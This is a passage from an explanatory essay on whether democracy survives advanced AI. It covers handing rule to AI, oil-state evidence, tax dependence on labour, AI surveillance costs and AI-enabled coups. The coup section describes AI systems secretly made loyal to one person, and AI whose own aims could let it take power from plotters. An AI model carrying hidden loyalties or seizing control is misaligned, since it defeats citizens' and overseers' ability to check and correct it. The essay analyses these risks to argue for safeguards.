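Connor Williams calls handover extremely unpopular with the public, but surveys on related questions show more mixed opinions. In 2021 the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain asked whether people would support cutting the number of national legislators and giving those seats to an algorithm. About 51 percent of Europeans and 75 percent of Chinese respondents said yes, while 60 percent of Americans were opposed. The survey predates ChatGPT, and some respondents may have been expressing dissatisfaction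 with politicians. Replacing some members of parliament is also a much smaller step than giving up control permanently.

In a 2025 survey of Americans by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64 percent said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Neither survey included a question about permanently handing power to an AI that people had good reason to trust, so the results don't show whether people object to AI rule itself or to the risk that it would go wrong.

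### An AI that always governs well

Philosophers have long argued over the same point in more general terms. On an *instrumental* view, democracy is valuable for its results, such as peace, prosperity and the removal of bad rulers. On an *intrinsic* view, it is also valuable in itself, because it treats people as equals who rule themselves. Suppose the owners of the block of flats can appoint an AI manager that will never make a bad decision, if they give up voting for good. The roof won't leak and the fees will be fair, so losing the vote matters only on the intrinsic view.

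Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that people should judge political systems, like hammers, by how well they work. He thinks many voters are too ignorant or biased to have power over others, and that citizens have a right to competent government. He would give knowledgeable people more influence if that led to better decisions, though he would test such systems on a small scale first. On his view, the owners have good reason to appoint the AI. Popper's defence of elections gives them no reason against it, because they will never have a bad manager to remove. But the example assumes that the AI is reliable, and real owners would have to find out whether it was. An instrumentalist who doubted that they could do so would have strong reasons to keep elections as a safeguard.

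In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund argues that knowing the right answer doesn't entitle anyone to be obeyed. A doctor may know best what her neighbour should eat, but she can't order him to eat it. Estlund thinks political power needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. But he also requires democracy to make fairly good decisions, because if treating citizens equally were all that mattered, they could just toss a coin.

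Every reasonable owner might accept the AI's judgement on whether the roof will last another winter, but they are less likely to all accept its judgement on whether a quiet garden is worth more than a playground. Estlund's view therefore leaves room for giving an AI authority over some technical questions, but much less for letting it also decide what matters most.

Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that people must be able to *see* that society treats them as equals. Everyone's judgement is fallible and tends to favour their own interests, so citizens who disagree about justice need a procedure that visibly gives each of them an equal say. The AI manager might weigh the owners' interests perfectly, but an owner who lost a dispute would have to take this on trust. All the owners would also be like children, whose interests count but whose judgement doesn't.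 A supporter of handover can reply that no person is ranked below another, because all have lost their votes. To reject the AI, a follower of Christiano has to hold that losing one's say matters even when everyone else has lost theirs too.

In *Rule Over None* (2014), Niko Kolodny argues that democracy matters because it prevents some people from being the social inferiors of others. If an apartment building's manager is only a machine and no person controls it, the owners are no more inferior to it than they are to the weather. They may even be more equal, because the penthouse owner can no longer bully the committee. Kolodny's concern about inferiority returns if the machine is enough like a person to count as a superior, or if the company that built it can change its instructions. A real AI ruler would have makers, and its values would have come from somewhere.

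Jack Despain Zhou, who writes "I do not consent" in his essay on handover, would reject the example itself. He argues that every person and every society is a coalition of competing wills, which no single authority can represent, so a permanent settlement creates permanent losers who are right to resist it. In the building, the AI manager might have excellent reasons to choose the playground over the garden, but the opposite choice would be just as defensible. With annual votes, the gardeners could try again the next year. The AI could compensate them or alternate between the two uses, but they would have no say in whether that was enough.

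### Voting to give up the vote

If the owners unanimously choose the AI, it seems undemocratic to stop them. John Stuart Mill considered a similar problem in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that people may not sell themselves into slavery, because they would give up the freedom that justified letting them choose. Germany's constitution applies a comparable principle to the state by forbidding any amendment that would abolish democracy, however large the majority.

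Voters have approved their own loss of power before. In December 1851, after Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte had dissolved the French parliament by force, he asked voters to approve his coup. By official figures, more than seven million voted yes and about 640,000 voted no, though the vote was far from free. A second vote a year later made him emperor. The French got their republic back because he lost a war to Prussia in 1870. An AI that never made mistakes like that war would be a much better ruler, but it would also be much harder to remove.

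A permanent handover would also bind people who never voted on it. Suppose 60 percent of adults vote for it, and adults are spread evenly between the ages of 18 and 78. Thirty years later, half of all adults will have been too young to vote or not yet born, so only 30 percent will have agreed to it. After sixty years, none will have. Every constitution binds later generations to some extent, but citizens can usually amend or replace it. Christiano holds that a democratic majority loses its authority when it takes away the political rights of a minority, because its authority comes from the equality of citizens. The same objection seems to apply to a generation that takes those rights from all later ones.

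The objection is much weaker if the handover has a time limit. A country could put an AI in charge for ten years, hold a vote on whether to continue, and require the AI to step down if it lost. This would meet the standard for survival, because whoever held office could be voted out of it. Citizens would need to keep enough trained officials to take over, and a free press and opposition parties that could argue for a change. The AI would also have to give up power even when it was sure that voters were making a mistake. Alexander's fifth version contains no such requirement, and an AI asked to arrange the world as it saw fit might conclude that the next vote would harm people.

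## Whether citizens keep their influence once the state no longer needs their work

Citizens may have influence mainly because of elections, courts and long habit, or mainly because rulers need their work, taxes and military service. No country has yet done without its people's work, so the evidence about which explanation matters more comes from history and from states that rely on oil revenue.

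### Taxes, soldiers and rights

*Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), by the sociologist Charles Tilly, gives the best-known account of how people gained influence over rulers who needed them. European kings fought constantly and their wars grew more expensive, so they needed money that merchants and landowners could hide or refuse to hand over. They got more by bargaining, and the assemblies that agreed to taxes gained a say in how rulers spent them. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage describe a later bargain over soldiers. They compared twenty countries over two centuries and found that governments raised taxes on the rich most steeply during wars fought with huge conscript armies. The top American income tax rate rose from 7 percent in 1913 to 77 percent in 1918. Extending the vote did much less by itself to raise taxes on the rich.

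But being needed helps people only if they can refuse and the ruler has no substitute for them. In Tilly's account, Russian tsars, who had few rich towns to bargain with, bound peasants to the land and took their sons for the army. Stalin needed every worker and soldier he could get but gave them no say. The sociologist Miguel Centeno showed that nineteenth-century Latin American governments often paid for wars by borrowing or by selling commodities, such as Peru's guano, and so had less reason to bargain with taxpayers.

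Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, explains why workers became hard to replace in the industrial age. Before then, land was scarce, and populations grew until most people earned just enough to survive. Industry made machines plentiful, so labour became the scarce input, and both output and the average return to labour rose about twentyfold. Korinek writes industrial output as Y = A·F(K, L), where A is technology, K is capital and L is human labour. With AGI it becomes Y = A·F(K, L + M), where M is machines that can do anything a worker can. Because M is added to L, one more machine is as useful as one more worker, and labour stops being scarce because factories can keep building machines.

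### What oil did to dictatorships and democracies

The closest existing test is the rentier state, which gets its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its people's work. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 to check whether a country's oil exports, as a share of its economy, predicted its score on a 0-to-10 democracy scale five years later. It controlled for several other influences, including income and how democratic the country already was. Oil by itself lowered the score by about 1.5 points in a country as dependent on it as Nigeria or Kuwait. Mineral exports also lowered scores, but exports of food and other crops, which employ far more people and bring governments less money, did not.

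The damage was greatest in poor countries. In Ross's model, a new field exporting $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income per person were $800, but by only 0.16 points if it were $8,000.

Ross tested several explanations for why oil harms democracy. Governments with oil money can tax lightly, which gives people less reason to demand a say, and can spend more on buying support or on internal security. Adding taxation to his model reduced the estimated harm from oil by only 17 percent, and the link between taxes and democracy faded within two or three years. He also quotes John Waterbury, a specialist on the Middle East, who found that heavy taxes there had provoked revolts but no pressure for democracy. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) describes an experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia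 that better supports the tax explanation. Villagers monitored their officials more closely when the experiment involved taxation, but not when it involved a windfall.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged the idea that oil was to blame, since oil countries might have been dictatorships anyway. They collected data from 1800 to 2006 and compared each country with its own past, so that lasting differences between countries could not affect the result. They found no resource curse, and judged 45 of the 53 countries that relied on natural resources to be unaffected or better off. Ross had already reported, in a footnote to his first study, that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he used a similar method.

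Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that each side was partly right. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Foreign companies kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments across the developing world nationalised their oil industries. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate, but after 1980 those without oil did so more than twice as often. Haber and Menaldo had noticed that most oil countries became a little more democratic over time, but the rest of the world was democratising faster.

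Oil seems to have helped dictators stay in power only once the state received the money. AI profits now go to private companies, as most oil profits did before the 1970s.

These studies mostly concern dictatorships that failed to become democratic, whereas the fear about AI is that existing democracies will fail. Ross's later review finds strong evidence that oil prolongs dictatorships but mixed evidence about democracies. Some studies find that oil makes democracies more stable, others find no effect, and a few suggest that it helps rich democracies with strong institutions and endangers poorer ones. All seven studies of local government in the review, from countries such as Brazil, India and the United States, found that windfalls help elected officials stay in office. A democracy with plenty of AI revenue might therefore keep its elections while its incumbents become harder to beat.

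### Norway, Guyana and Oman

Norway, the usual example of a democracy that handled oil well, had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil in the late 1960s. Such a history seems to matter generally. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014 and found signs of an oil curse when they didn't account for earlier democratic institutions.

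*Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll, 2026) examines Guyana, which was a much more fragile democracy when ExxonMobil found vast oil deposits off its coast in 2015. Income per person has tripled since production began in late 2019. In 2020 the governing party lost an election and refused for five months to hand over power. It left office after a court ruling and pressure from abroad. The resource curse may have contributed, but the same party had rigged elections decades before the discovery, and most of the people Swenson and Schmoll interviewed blamed distrust between ethnic groups and a lack of commitment to democratic rules. Guyana has had oil money for only a few years, so it is too early to say its democracy is safe.

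Norway's success may not carry over to a state that no longer needs its people's work, because Norwegians still work and pay for much of their state. Oil provides about 30 percent of Norwegian government revenue, compared with 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, according to *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine.

Some Gulf monarchies have treated their people well, even though they had no established democracy when the oil money arrived. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had about the same resource income per person. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while a small group around the president kept the oil money. Eibl and Hertog argue that such differences arise because rulers who face a serious threat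 of revolt have a reason to placate their people with public services.

Oman is a useful example for thinking about AI because it shows that a state that hardly needs its people's taxes can still keep them comfortable. Omanis became healthier and richer without gaining the power to remove their ruler. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, wrongly claims that most citizens of oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

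### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine argue that AI could put every government in the position of an oil state, a comparison that Kulveit and colleagues also make. Governments build schools and roads partly because skilled people produce more and pay more tax. Companies compete for those people by offering good pay and conditions. If AI does the work more cheaply, neither kind of spending brings a return. Parents may still want human teachers, but a government that gains nothing from educated workers has less reason to pay for schools.

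Drago and Laine expect this "intelligence curse" to be stronger than the oil version. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop their people's skills, whereas AI keeps improving. Oil states also still need people to run the government and the army, work that AI could do too. In Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, between 80 and 90 percent of working citizens have public-sector jobs, according to Swenson and Schmoll.

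Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Oil money usually goes straight to the state, often from foreign buyers, but a government would have to collect AI money from companies at home. It would depend on those companies and might listen to them more than to voters, which is a different problem from a ruler who depends on nobody. One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected to its contrast between Norway and the Democratic Republic of Congo, because the two countries differ in too many ways for the contrast to prove that good institutions made the difference. The reader also doubted that AI would be able to do every job and yet remain safely under its owners' control.

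Drago and Laine accept that rulers also respond to people who can vote them out, but this may matter more than they allow. Pensioners, for example, do no paid work, yet rich countries spend on average about 8 percent of national income on public pensions, and politicians who try to cut them often face a backlash. This example may not apply to a state that no longer needs workers, though, because pensioners live in a society that still depends on them, and the workers who pay for pensions expect to draw one later.

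Drago and Laine say the curse will happen unless people act. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers a similar collapse of democratic institutions unlikely but very bad (a *tail risk*), and thinks AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. The record of oil states fits Carvalho's view better, at least for old and rich democracies.

### Who pays for the state

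An invented example shows how automation could change a government's budget. Workers earn 60 of a country's total income of 100 and pay 30 percent tax on their earnings. Owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and company shares, earn the other 40 and pay 20 percent. Automation then reduces the workers' share to 20.

| | Labour earns 60 | Labour earns 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from labour | 18 | 6 |
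| Tax from capital | 8 | 16 |
| Total revenue | 26 | 22 |
| Labour's share of revenue | 69% | 27% |
| Revenue lost if a tenth of labour income stops | 7% | 3% |
| Revenue lost if a tenth of capital moves abroad | 3% | 7% |

The missing revenue is the easier problem. Raising the tax on capital from 20 to 25 percent would bring the total back to 26, and if the economy doubled in size, the old rates would bring in 44. Neither would restore workers' leverage over the government. A strike that stopped a tenth of all wages used to cost the government 7 percent of its revenue and now costs it 3 percent. If owners moved a tenth of their capital abroad, the government would once have lost 3 percent of its revenue and would now lose 7 percent.

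Real governments depend on taxing work to different degrees. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, reports that taxes on employment supplied just over 67 percent of American government revenue in 2024, close to the example's starting point, and 46 percent in the United Kingdom. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, social security contributions and personal income tax each supply roughly a quarter of tax revenue on average, although some of the income tax falls on investments and pensions. Drago and Laine put the share from corporate taxes at 11.5 percent in 2022.

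Taxes on spending bring in about another 30 percent. People without jobs would still pay these, but if they lived on state payments, the government would just be getting back part of what it had paid them.

Current tax rules may hasten the replacement of workers by machines. Dorrell cites Daron Acemoglu's estimate that taxes add about 25 percent to the cost of American workers but only 5 percent to the cost of software and equipment. But shifting the tax burden to capital could reduce household income. Researchers at the International Monetary Fund estimated that a 15 percent tax on capital income in the United Kingdom would cost households more than twice as much in lost income as it raised in revenue.

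### Whether wealth protects democracy

One of the best-known findings in political science gives more reason for hope. In *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (1997), Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi examined how democracies fared between 1950 and 1990. Those with incomes below $1,000 per person could expect to last about eight years. None fell with an income per person above $6,055 (roughly $18,000 in today's money), Argentina's level in 1975, shortly before a military coup. Thirty-two democracies spent a combined 736 years above that level.

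Later events and research have weakened this finding without overturning it. Thailand's democracy fell to a coup in 2006, when the country was richer than Argentina had been when its democracy fell. In 2020 V-Dem stopped counting Hungary as a democracy, although Hungary was far richer than either. Acemoglu, Robinson and two co-authors showed in 2008 that the link between income and democracy disappears when researchers compare each country with its own past. But when Treisman more recently looked specifically at breakdowns, most of his estimates still showed that richer democracies were safer.

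Nearly all of these countries became rich through their people's work. Ross criticized Przeworski and Limongi for leaving out six oil-rich states on the Arabian Peninsula. None of the six was a democracy, so including them could not have added a case of a rich democracy collapsing. But they show that a country can become rich from oil without becoming democratic.

Whether wealth from AI would protect democracy depends on why wealth protects it now. Przeworski argues that people in a rich country can live well even when their party loses an election, so they would risk too much by fighting the result. This could hold whatever the source of the wealth, as long as the losers get a share of it. Another explanation, which Ross takes from the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, is that development gives people education and specialised skills, which increase their bargaining power against elites.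 Automation would make those skills less valuable. On either explanation, a high average income would offer little protection if most of it went to a few people.

### Jobs and wages so far

Labour's share of income in the United States fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, according to official figures cited by Autor and Kausik (2026) in *Resolving the automation paradox*. They argue that this decline raised the average wage. The average wage equals labour's share multiplied by output per worker, so it rises whenever automation increases output per worker enough to outweigh the fall in the share. If output per worker rises from 100 to 130 while labour's share falls from 60 to 50 percent, the average wage rises from 60 to 65. Autor and Kausik attribute about 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share. They expect further automation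 to raise average wages in all twelve industrialised countries they studied.

Their estimates describe economies like today's, in which people still do most of the work. In the same model, wages are zero when labour's share is zero, so the benefit must end at some point. The model also assumes competitive markets. If labour's share falls because dominant companies keep more of the income, wages should fall as well. In the other eleven countries, however, labour's share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021.

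Workers' pay can rise while their bargaining power falls, which matters for democracy. The workers whose pay rose from 60 to 65 are better off, but the country depends less on them than before. Autor and Kausik warn that if workers own little of the capital, democracies could face the political troubles of mineral-rich countries.

Evidence from 2026 on AI and young workers is mixed. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in August that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. In October the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no clear fall in the total number employed. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in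 jobs with little exposure to AI. AI may be making it harder to start a career in some occupations, but the state is still far from being able to do without its workers.

What happens next depends on how much work remains for people. Dorrell describes a model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages can rise indefinitely if automation is slow enough, but they collapse if machines can do everything.

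### Remedies that give income and remedies that give power

Most proposed remedies would replace people's wages, but few would replace the influence that came with them. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*, calls for "universal AI dividends", which would pay everyone a share of the wealth AI produces. *Position* proposes that governments tax AI use by the token, the small unit of text that models process, while they still have a reason to look after citizens. Acting early makes sense if citizens are losing bargaining power, but a later government could repeal the tax or keep the money.

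Alaska has tried something similar with oil, paying nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on its oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no automatic right to it. In 2018 voters elected a governor who had promised larger payments. The dividend gave Alaskans an income and a good reason to vote, but what control they had over it came from voting.

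Rules about how a fund may spend its money are no more secure. Swenson and Schmoll quote an older verdict that such funds "may work only when they are not needed". Guyana, for example, created an oil fund in 2019 with strict limits on withdrawals. Two years later a new government rewrote the law, and in 2024 it raised the limits sharply.

A public fund could even make the state less dependent on its citizens. In the tax example, suppose the government owns half of the capital after automation. It receives 40 from that capital, 8 in tax from private owners and 6 in tax from workers, so workers supply only 11 percent of its revenue. The government is much richer, and its position is closer to that of a Gulf monarchy.

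Suppose instead that ordinary citizens own that half individually and pay the usual 20 percent tax on it. They supply 8 in tax as owners and 6 as workers, or 64 percent of a total of 22, which is almost as much as before automation. Individual ownership therefore better preserves the state's dependence on its people, provided they don't sell their shares to the rich. But small shareholders have less leverage than workers, because the government doesn't need their cooperation when a company can deduct their tax before it pays them.

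Shared ownership of computing power might give citizens something they could withhold. In 2024 Sam Altman suggested that everyone could receive a share of the computing power that runs an advanced AI model, to use, sell or give away. If citizens together owned half of a country's computing power in equal shares, and a fifth of them withdrew theirs in protest, a tenth of the total would stop. This would resemble a strike, but workers can stop working without anyone else's help. The protesters would need the company running the data centres to follow their instructions, and the machines would be within reach of the police.

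## Whether AI lets rulers hold power without the cooperation of others

A ruler who no longer needs people's labor still needs some of them to follow orders. Someone has to guard the government, read intercepted messages, arrest journalists and manage the money. Any of these people can refuse, and if enough of them do, the ruler loses power, but AI could take over many of their jobs.

### What refusal can do

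On 13 March 1920, about 5,000 mutinous troops marched into Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist civil servant, as chancellor. The army's leaders declined to fight them, and the elected government fled. Kapp had troops and controlled the capital, but senior officials wouldn't carry out his instructions and the central bank wouldn't release money on his signature. About 12 million workers joined a general strike, and Kapp gave up after four days. A coup by Soviet hardliners also collapsed in August 1991, when an elite KGB unit balked at storming the Russian parliament in Moscow.

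Refusal often fails, though. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded. Plotters usually need only a few armed units to act and everyone else to stay at home.

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) studied refusal on a larger scale, comparing 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to bring down a government, end an occupation or win independence. Campaigns that relied mainly on strikes, boycotts and marches succeeded 53 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan argue that this is because unarmed campaigns attract far more people, including friends and relatives of the police and soldiers who face them, which makes the police and soldiers more likely to change sides. Part of the difference may arise because people choose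 peaceful methods where a regime already looks weak.

Nonviolent campaigns have since become less likely to succeed. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that they succeeded about 65 percent of the time in the 1990s but less than 34 percent after 2010. Violent campaigns did even worse, at 8 percent. The typical nonviolent campaign had also become smaller, and Chenoweth suspects that movements now rely too much on marches and on organising online, where governments can watch them. Most of this decline came before today's AI, so AI would strengthen governments that had already become better at surviving protest.

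### The price of watching everyone

Governments used to need many people to watch a population. Page gives the example of East Germany, whose secret police, the Stasi, had around 90,000 employees and roughly 190,000 informants near the end of the regime. That was about one employee or informant for every 60 people in a population of about 16 million. He warns that AI could let a state assign a monitor to every citizen.

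The table shows the estimated cost of that in a country the size of East Germany. It uses 2025 list prices for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's cheaper transcription service. Companies charge for text by the token, and 30,000 words come to about 40,000 tokens. The last row assumes a salary of $40,000 for each Stasi employee and no pay for informants.

| Daily task for each citizen | Price | Yearly cost per citizen | Yearly cost for 16 million |
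|---|---|---|---|
| Read 30,000 words and write a 750-word report (Google) | $0.10 per million tokens read, $0.40 per million written | $1.60 | $26 million |
| The same task (Anthropic) | $1 per million tokens read, $5 per million written | $16 | $263 million |
| Transcribe three hours of conversation (OpenAI) | $0.003 per minute | $197 | $3.2 billion |
| Employ 90,000 Stasi staff | $40,000 per person | $225 | $3.6 billion |

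Reading everyone's messages would therefore cost very little, and listening to everyone's conversations would cost about as much as the Stasi's payroll. A government that ran freely available models on its own computers could pay less. The estimate excludes the cost of microphones, cameras and obtaining the data, but people already carry phones that record much of what they say and do.

A government that uses AI to identify its opponents may still need many police to question the people it flags. Suppose one person in 1,000 in a country of 16 million is organising against the government, and the AI classifies 99 percent of people correctly. It would flag nearly all of the 16,000 organisers, along with about 160,000 people who have done nothing. Police would have to question about 176,000 suspects, roughly ten in eleven of them innocent. A government willing to punish innocent people could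 skip the questioning and use software to block every suspect's bank cards and train tickets, which would require hardly any police.

East Germany's collapse shows that a government can know about a protest and still be unable to stop it. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The authorities expected the march and had thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen ready, but local commanders let it go ahead. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Better surveillance wouldn't have changed those commanders' minds, though it might have helped the Stasi find the organisers before the crowd grew so large.

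### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that AI already helps a government suppress protest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) compared reports of 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with purchases of facial-recognition AI by the police and other security agencies, which they identified in a database of nearly three million government contracts. When unrest rose in a prefecture, an administrative area below a province, its security agencies bought more of this AI in the following quarter. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest led purchases to rise by about 0.2 standard deviations.

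It is harder to tell whether the AI worked, because police buy most of it where they expect unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used changes in the weather, which affect how likely people are to protest but don't depend on police decisions. If the AI suppresses protest, weather that favours protest should lead to less unrest where police have more AI.

They found that with one standard deviation more AI, such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. When police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by more than half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools. This makes it less likely that the results arose simply because well-run places had both more technology and less unrest.

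The result is uncertain. Police forces chose how much AI to buy, so places that bought a lot may differ from others in ways that Beraja and colleagues couldn't measure. Their unrest data come from news reports in China, which censors its press, although the pattern was similar for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest. In some versions of the analysis, the main estimate isn't statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Beraja and colleagues don't think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

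The study also found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and that a larger share of new hires worked at desks rather than on patrol. This is an early sign that the state needs fewer officers on the street, where they might refuse orders. Companies that won security contracts after unrest produced about 49 percent more software within two years and became roughly three times as likely to start exporting. China's spending on political control may therefore help develop tools that other governments can buy.

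### Seizing power with AI

Rulers could use AI to keep power, and a small group could also use it to take power. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove the main obstacle to a coup, the need for many people to join in or stand aside. Filan (2025) began episode 46 of the podcast AXRP by asking Davidson how people stage a coup without AI, which helps show what AI would change. Kapp's coup in Germany in 1920 failed because officials and workers refused to cooperate, and he would have needed far fewer of them if machines had run the ministries and the railways.

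The more people a plot needs, the harder it is to keep secret. For example, if a plot needs 500 officers and each independently has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is less than 1 percent. If five people and machines could do the same work, the chance would be about 95 percent. Real officers influence one another, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry most about who AI systems would obey. A president might replace soldiers and officials with AI that is loyal to him personally, even when his orders are illegal. Someone who helped build a government's AI might give it a loyalty that its users never discover. And if a few people had sole use of AI far better at strategy or hacking than anyone else's, other institutions might be unable to resist them. Such a coup could come from inside an elected government as easily as from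 a general or the head of a company.

The safeguards they propose aim to restore the checks that human reluctance now provides. Developers would train AI to refuse to help with a coup and let outside experts look for hidden loyalties. Several independent bodies would have access to the most powerful systems, so that no group had an unmatched advantage. Military AI would have to obey the law, and no single official would control all of it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) likewise think that superintelligent AI would need principles that override its operators' instructions, for the same reason that people want soldiers to refuse illegal orders.

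These safeguards are sensible, but the rule about illegal orders is hard to write. In a real crisis, a president and a parliament may each claim to be the lawful government. If an AI army decides between them, it resembles the "Kemalist AI" that Scott Alexander imagines, which lets politicians govern until it thinks they have gone too far. A more modest rule would have the AI stop and wait for a court to decide, but a plotter could then start a legal dispute just to keep the army in its barracks.

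Critics can fairly object that a coup takes physical force, and that armies are slow to replace their soldiers. Several groups may also have equally good AI, in which case none could overpower the rest. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, the leading project would pull further ahead if progress were faster, lasted longer and relied less on outsiders, and the evidence doesn't rule out progress that is very fast, sustained and concentrated. The danger therefore depends on progress that nobody can forecast well, but most of the safeguards would be a small burden compared with the harm they are meant to prevent.

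Using AI to seize power would also be a large risk for the plotters. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that they would have to trust the AI, since they couldn't easily use other people to keep it under control. If the AI had aims of its own, they might be handing power to it. This risk might deter only a few plotters, because people who attempt coups are not usually cautious.

### Between an overbearing state and a powerless one

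Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that a weaker state does not necessarily make people freer. In their account, freedom lasts only within a narrow range where the state and society are each strong enough to check the other. When the state is too strong for society to check, it becomes a "Despotic Leviathan" that dominates its people. They call a state too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights an "Absent Leviathan".

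Acemoglu and Robinson didn't plot actual countries, so Songhori (2026), in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, asked AI models to score twelve countries on scales from 0 to 10. One model gave Lebanon about 4.8 for society and 1.9 for the state, well below the corridor. China was far above it. Chile left the corridor with the coup of 1973 and moved back towards it after 1990. The scores illustrate the idea but are weak evidence for it. The same model put India inside the corridor, with about 8 for society and 8.5 for the state, although V-Dem no longer counts India as a democracy.

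Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, argue that AGI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. It could strengthen the state through "perfect enforcement". Many laws work tolerably only because the police overlook small violations. Human drivers often roll slowly through a stop sign at an empty junction, but when Tesla's self-driving software did the same, American regulators had the company recall it in 2022. If cameras and AI recorded every such offence by every person, a government could find a lawful reason to arrest almost any opponent. Bullock and colleagues think perfect enforcement could also force legislators to fix bad laws that people now put up with because the police rarely enforce them.

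The state could also fail to keep up with private uses of AI. Criminals could use it to invent identities and hide money. Billions of AI agents acting for their owners could make more transactions than any tax office could track, and organisations made up largely of such agents might outcompete government bodies. If the state fell far enough behind, citizens would have less reason to turn to it for protection or to accept its authority.

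Acemoglu and Robinson's chart is less helpful here because it has only two axes. An AI company that outgrew the government would count as part of society, but its success would not give ordinary citizens more power. Citizens could end up with a state that watches them closely but cannot control the company that supplies its software. This country might even appear inside the corridor on the chart.

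Bullock and colleagues recommend keeping human officials alongside AI, testing new arrangements locally, and using technology that limits what the state can see. A benefits office, for instance, could confirm that someone's income was below the limit without learning the exact amount. Such tools would help protect citizens from curious or careless officials, but they would do much less against a government determined to get around them. They therefore still depend on courts and elections that can restrain the government.

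### Whether rivalry between states rewards democracy

A democracy that keeps all these limits on its own power might fall behind rivals that have none. Ian Bremmer, who founded the political risk firm Eurasia Group, fears that AI will favour closed countries. In an essay in Nepali Times, he returns to a "J-curve" he drew about twenty years ago, which plots countries' stability against their openness. Tightly closed countries are fairly stable, half-open ones are the least stable, and mature democracies are stable because they are open.

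Bremmer expects AI to make countries at both ends of the curve more fragile at first. As the technology improves and a few governments and companies come to control it, he thinks it could strengthen autocracies and weaken democracies until closed countries are the more stable ones. He sees some hope in openly available models, such as one that Taiwanese engineers are building on DeepSeek, a Chinese system, although such models could also help people who want to do harm. His curve illustrates a forecast, and he offers no measurements for it. The Chinese evidence on facial recognition gives some support to his forecast for autocracies. There is less evidence for his forecast for democracies, since older democracies have so far been unlikely to break down.

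Some people conclude that, to protect democracy, the United States must build superintelligence before China does. Katzke and Futerman accept the main assumption, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, but argue that racing would still be a mistake. A rival that expected to lose everything might attack the data centres before the project was finished. Progress fast enough to give such an advantage would also leave little time to learn how to control the system. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of an AI that could defeat any foreign army could also overpower everyone else in their own country. The project would have to be fast and secret, so the public would have little chance to set limits on it.

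Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the race as a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. They illustrate it with invented scores, with higher numbers for better outcomes.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
| **United States races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

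If p is the chance that China holds back, the United States has an expected payoff of 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. With these payoffs, holding back is better whenever p is more than one in nine, so the United States needs only slight trust that China will hold back too.

The result depends heavily on the score for winning alone. If that score were 12 instead of 2, racing would be the better choice whatever China did. Katzke and Futerman set it low because the winner might face a war, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. But they treat each country as a single decision-maker. A president who expected to command the system personally might welcome the end of democratic checks, and so might want to race even though the risk of losing democracy gives citizens a reason for restraint.

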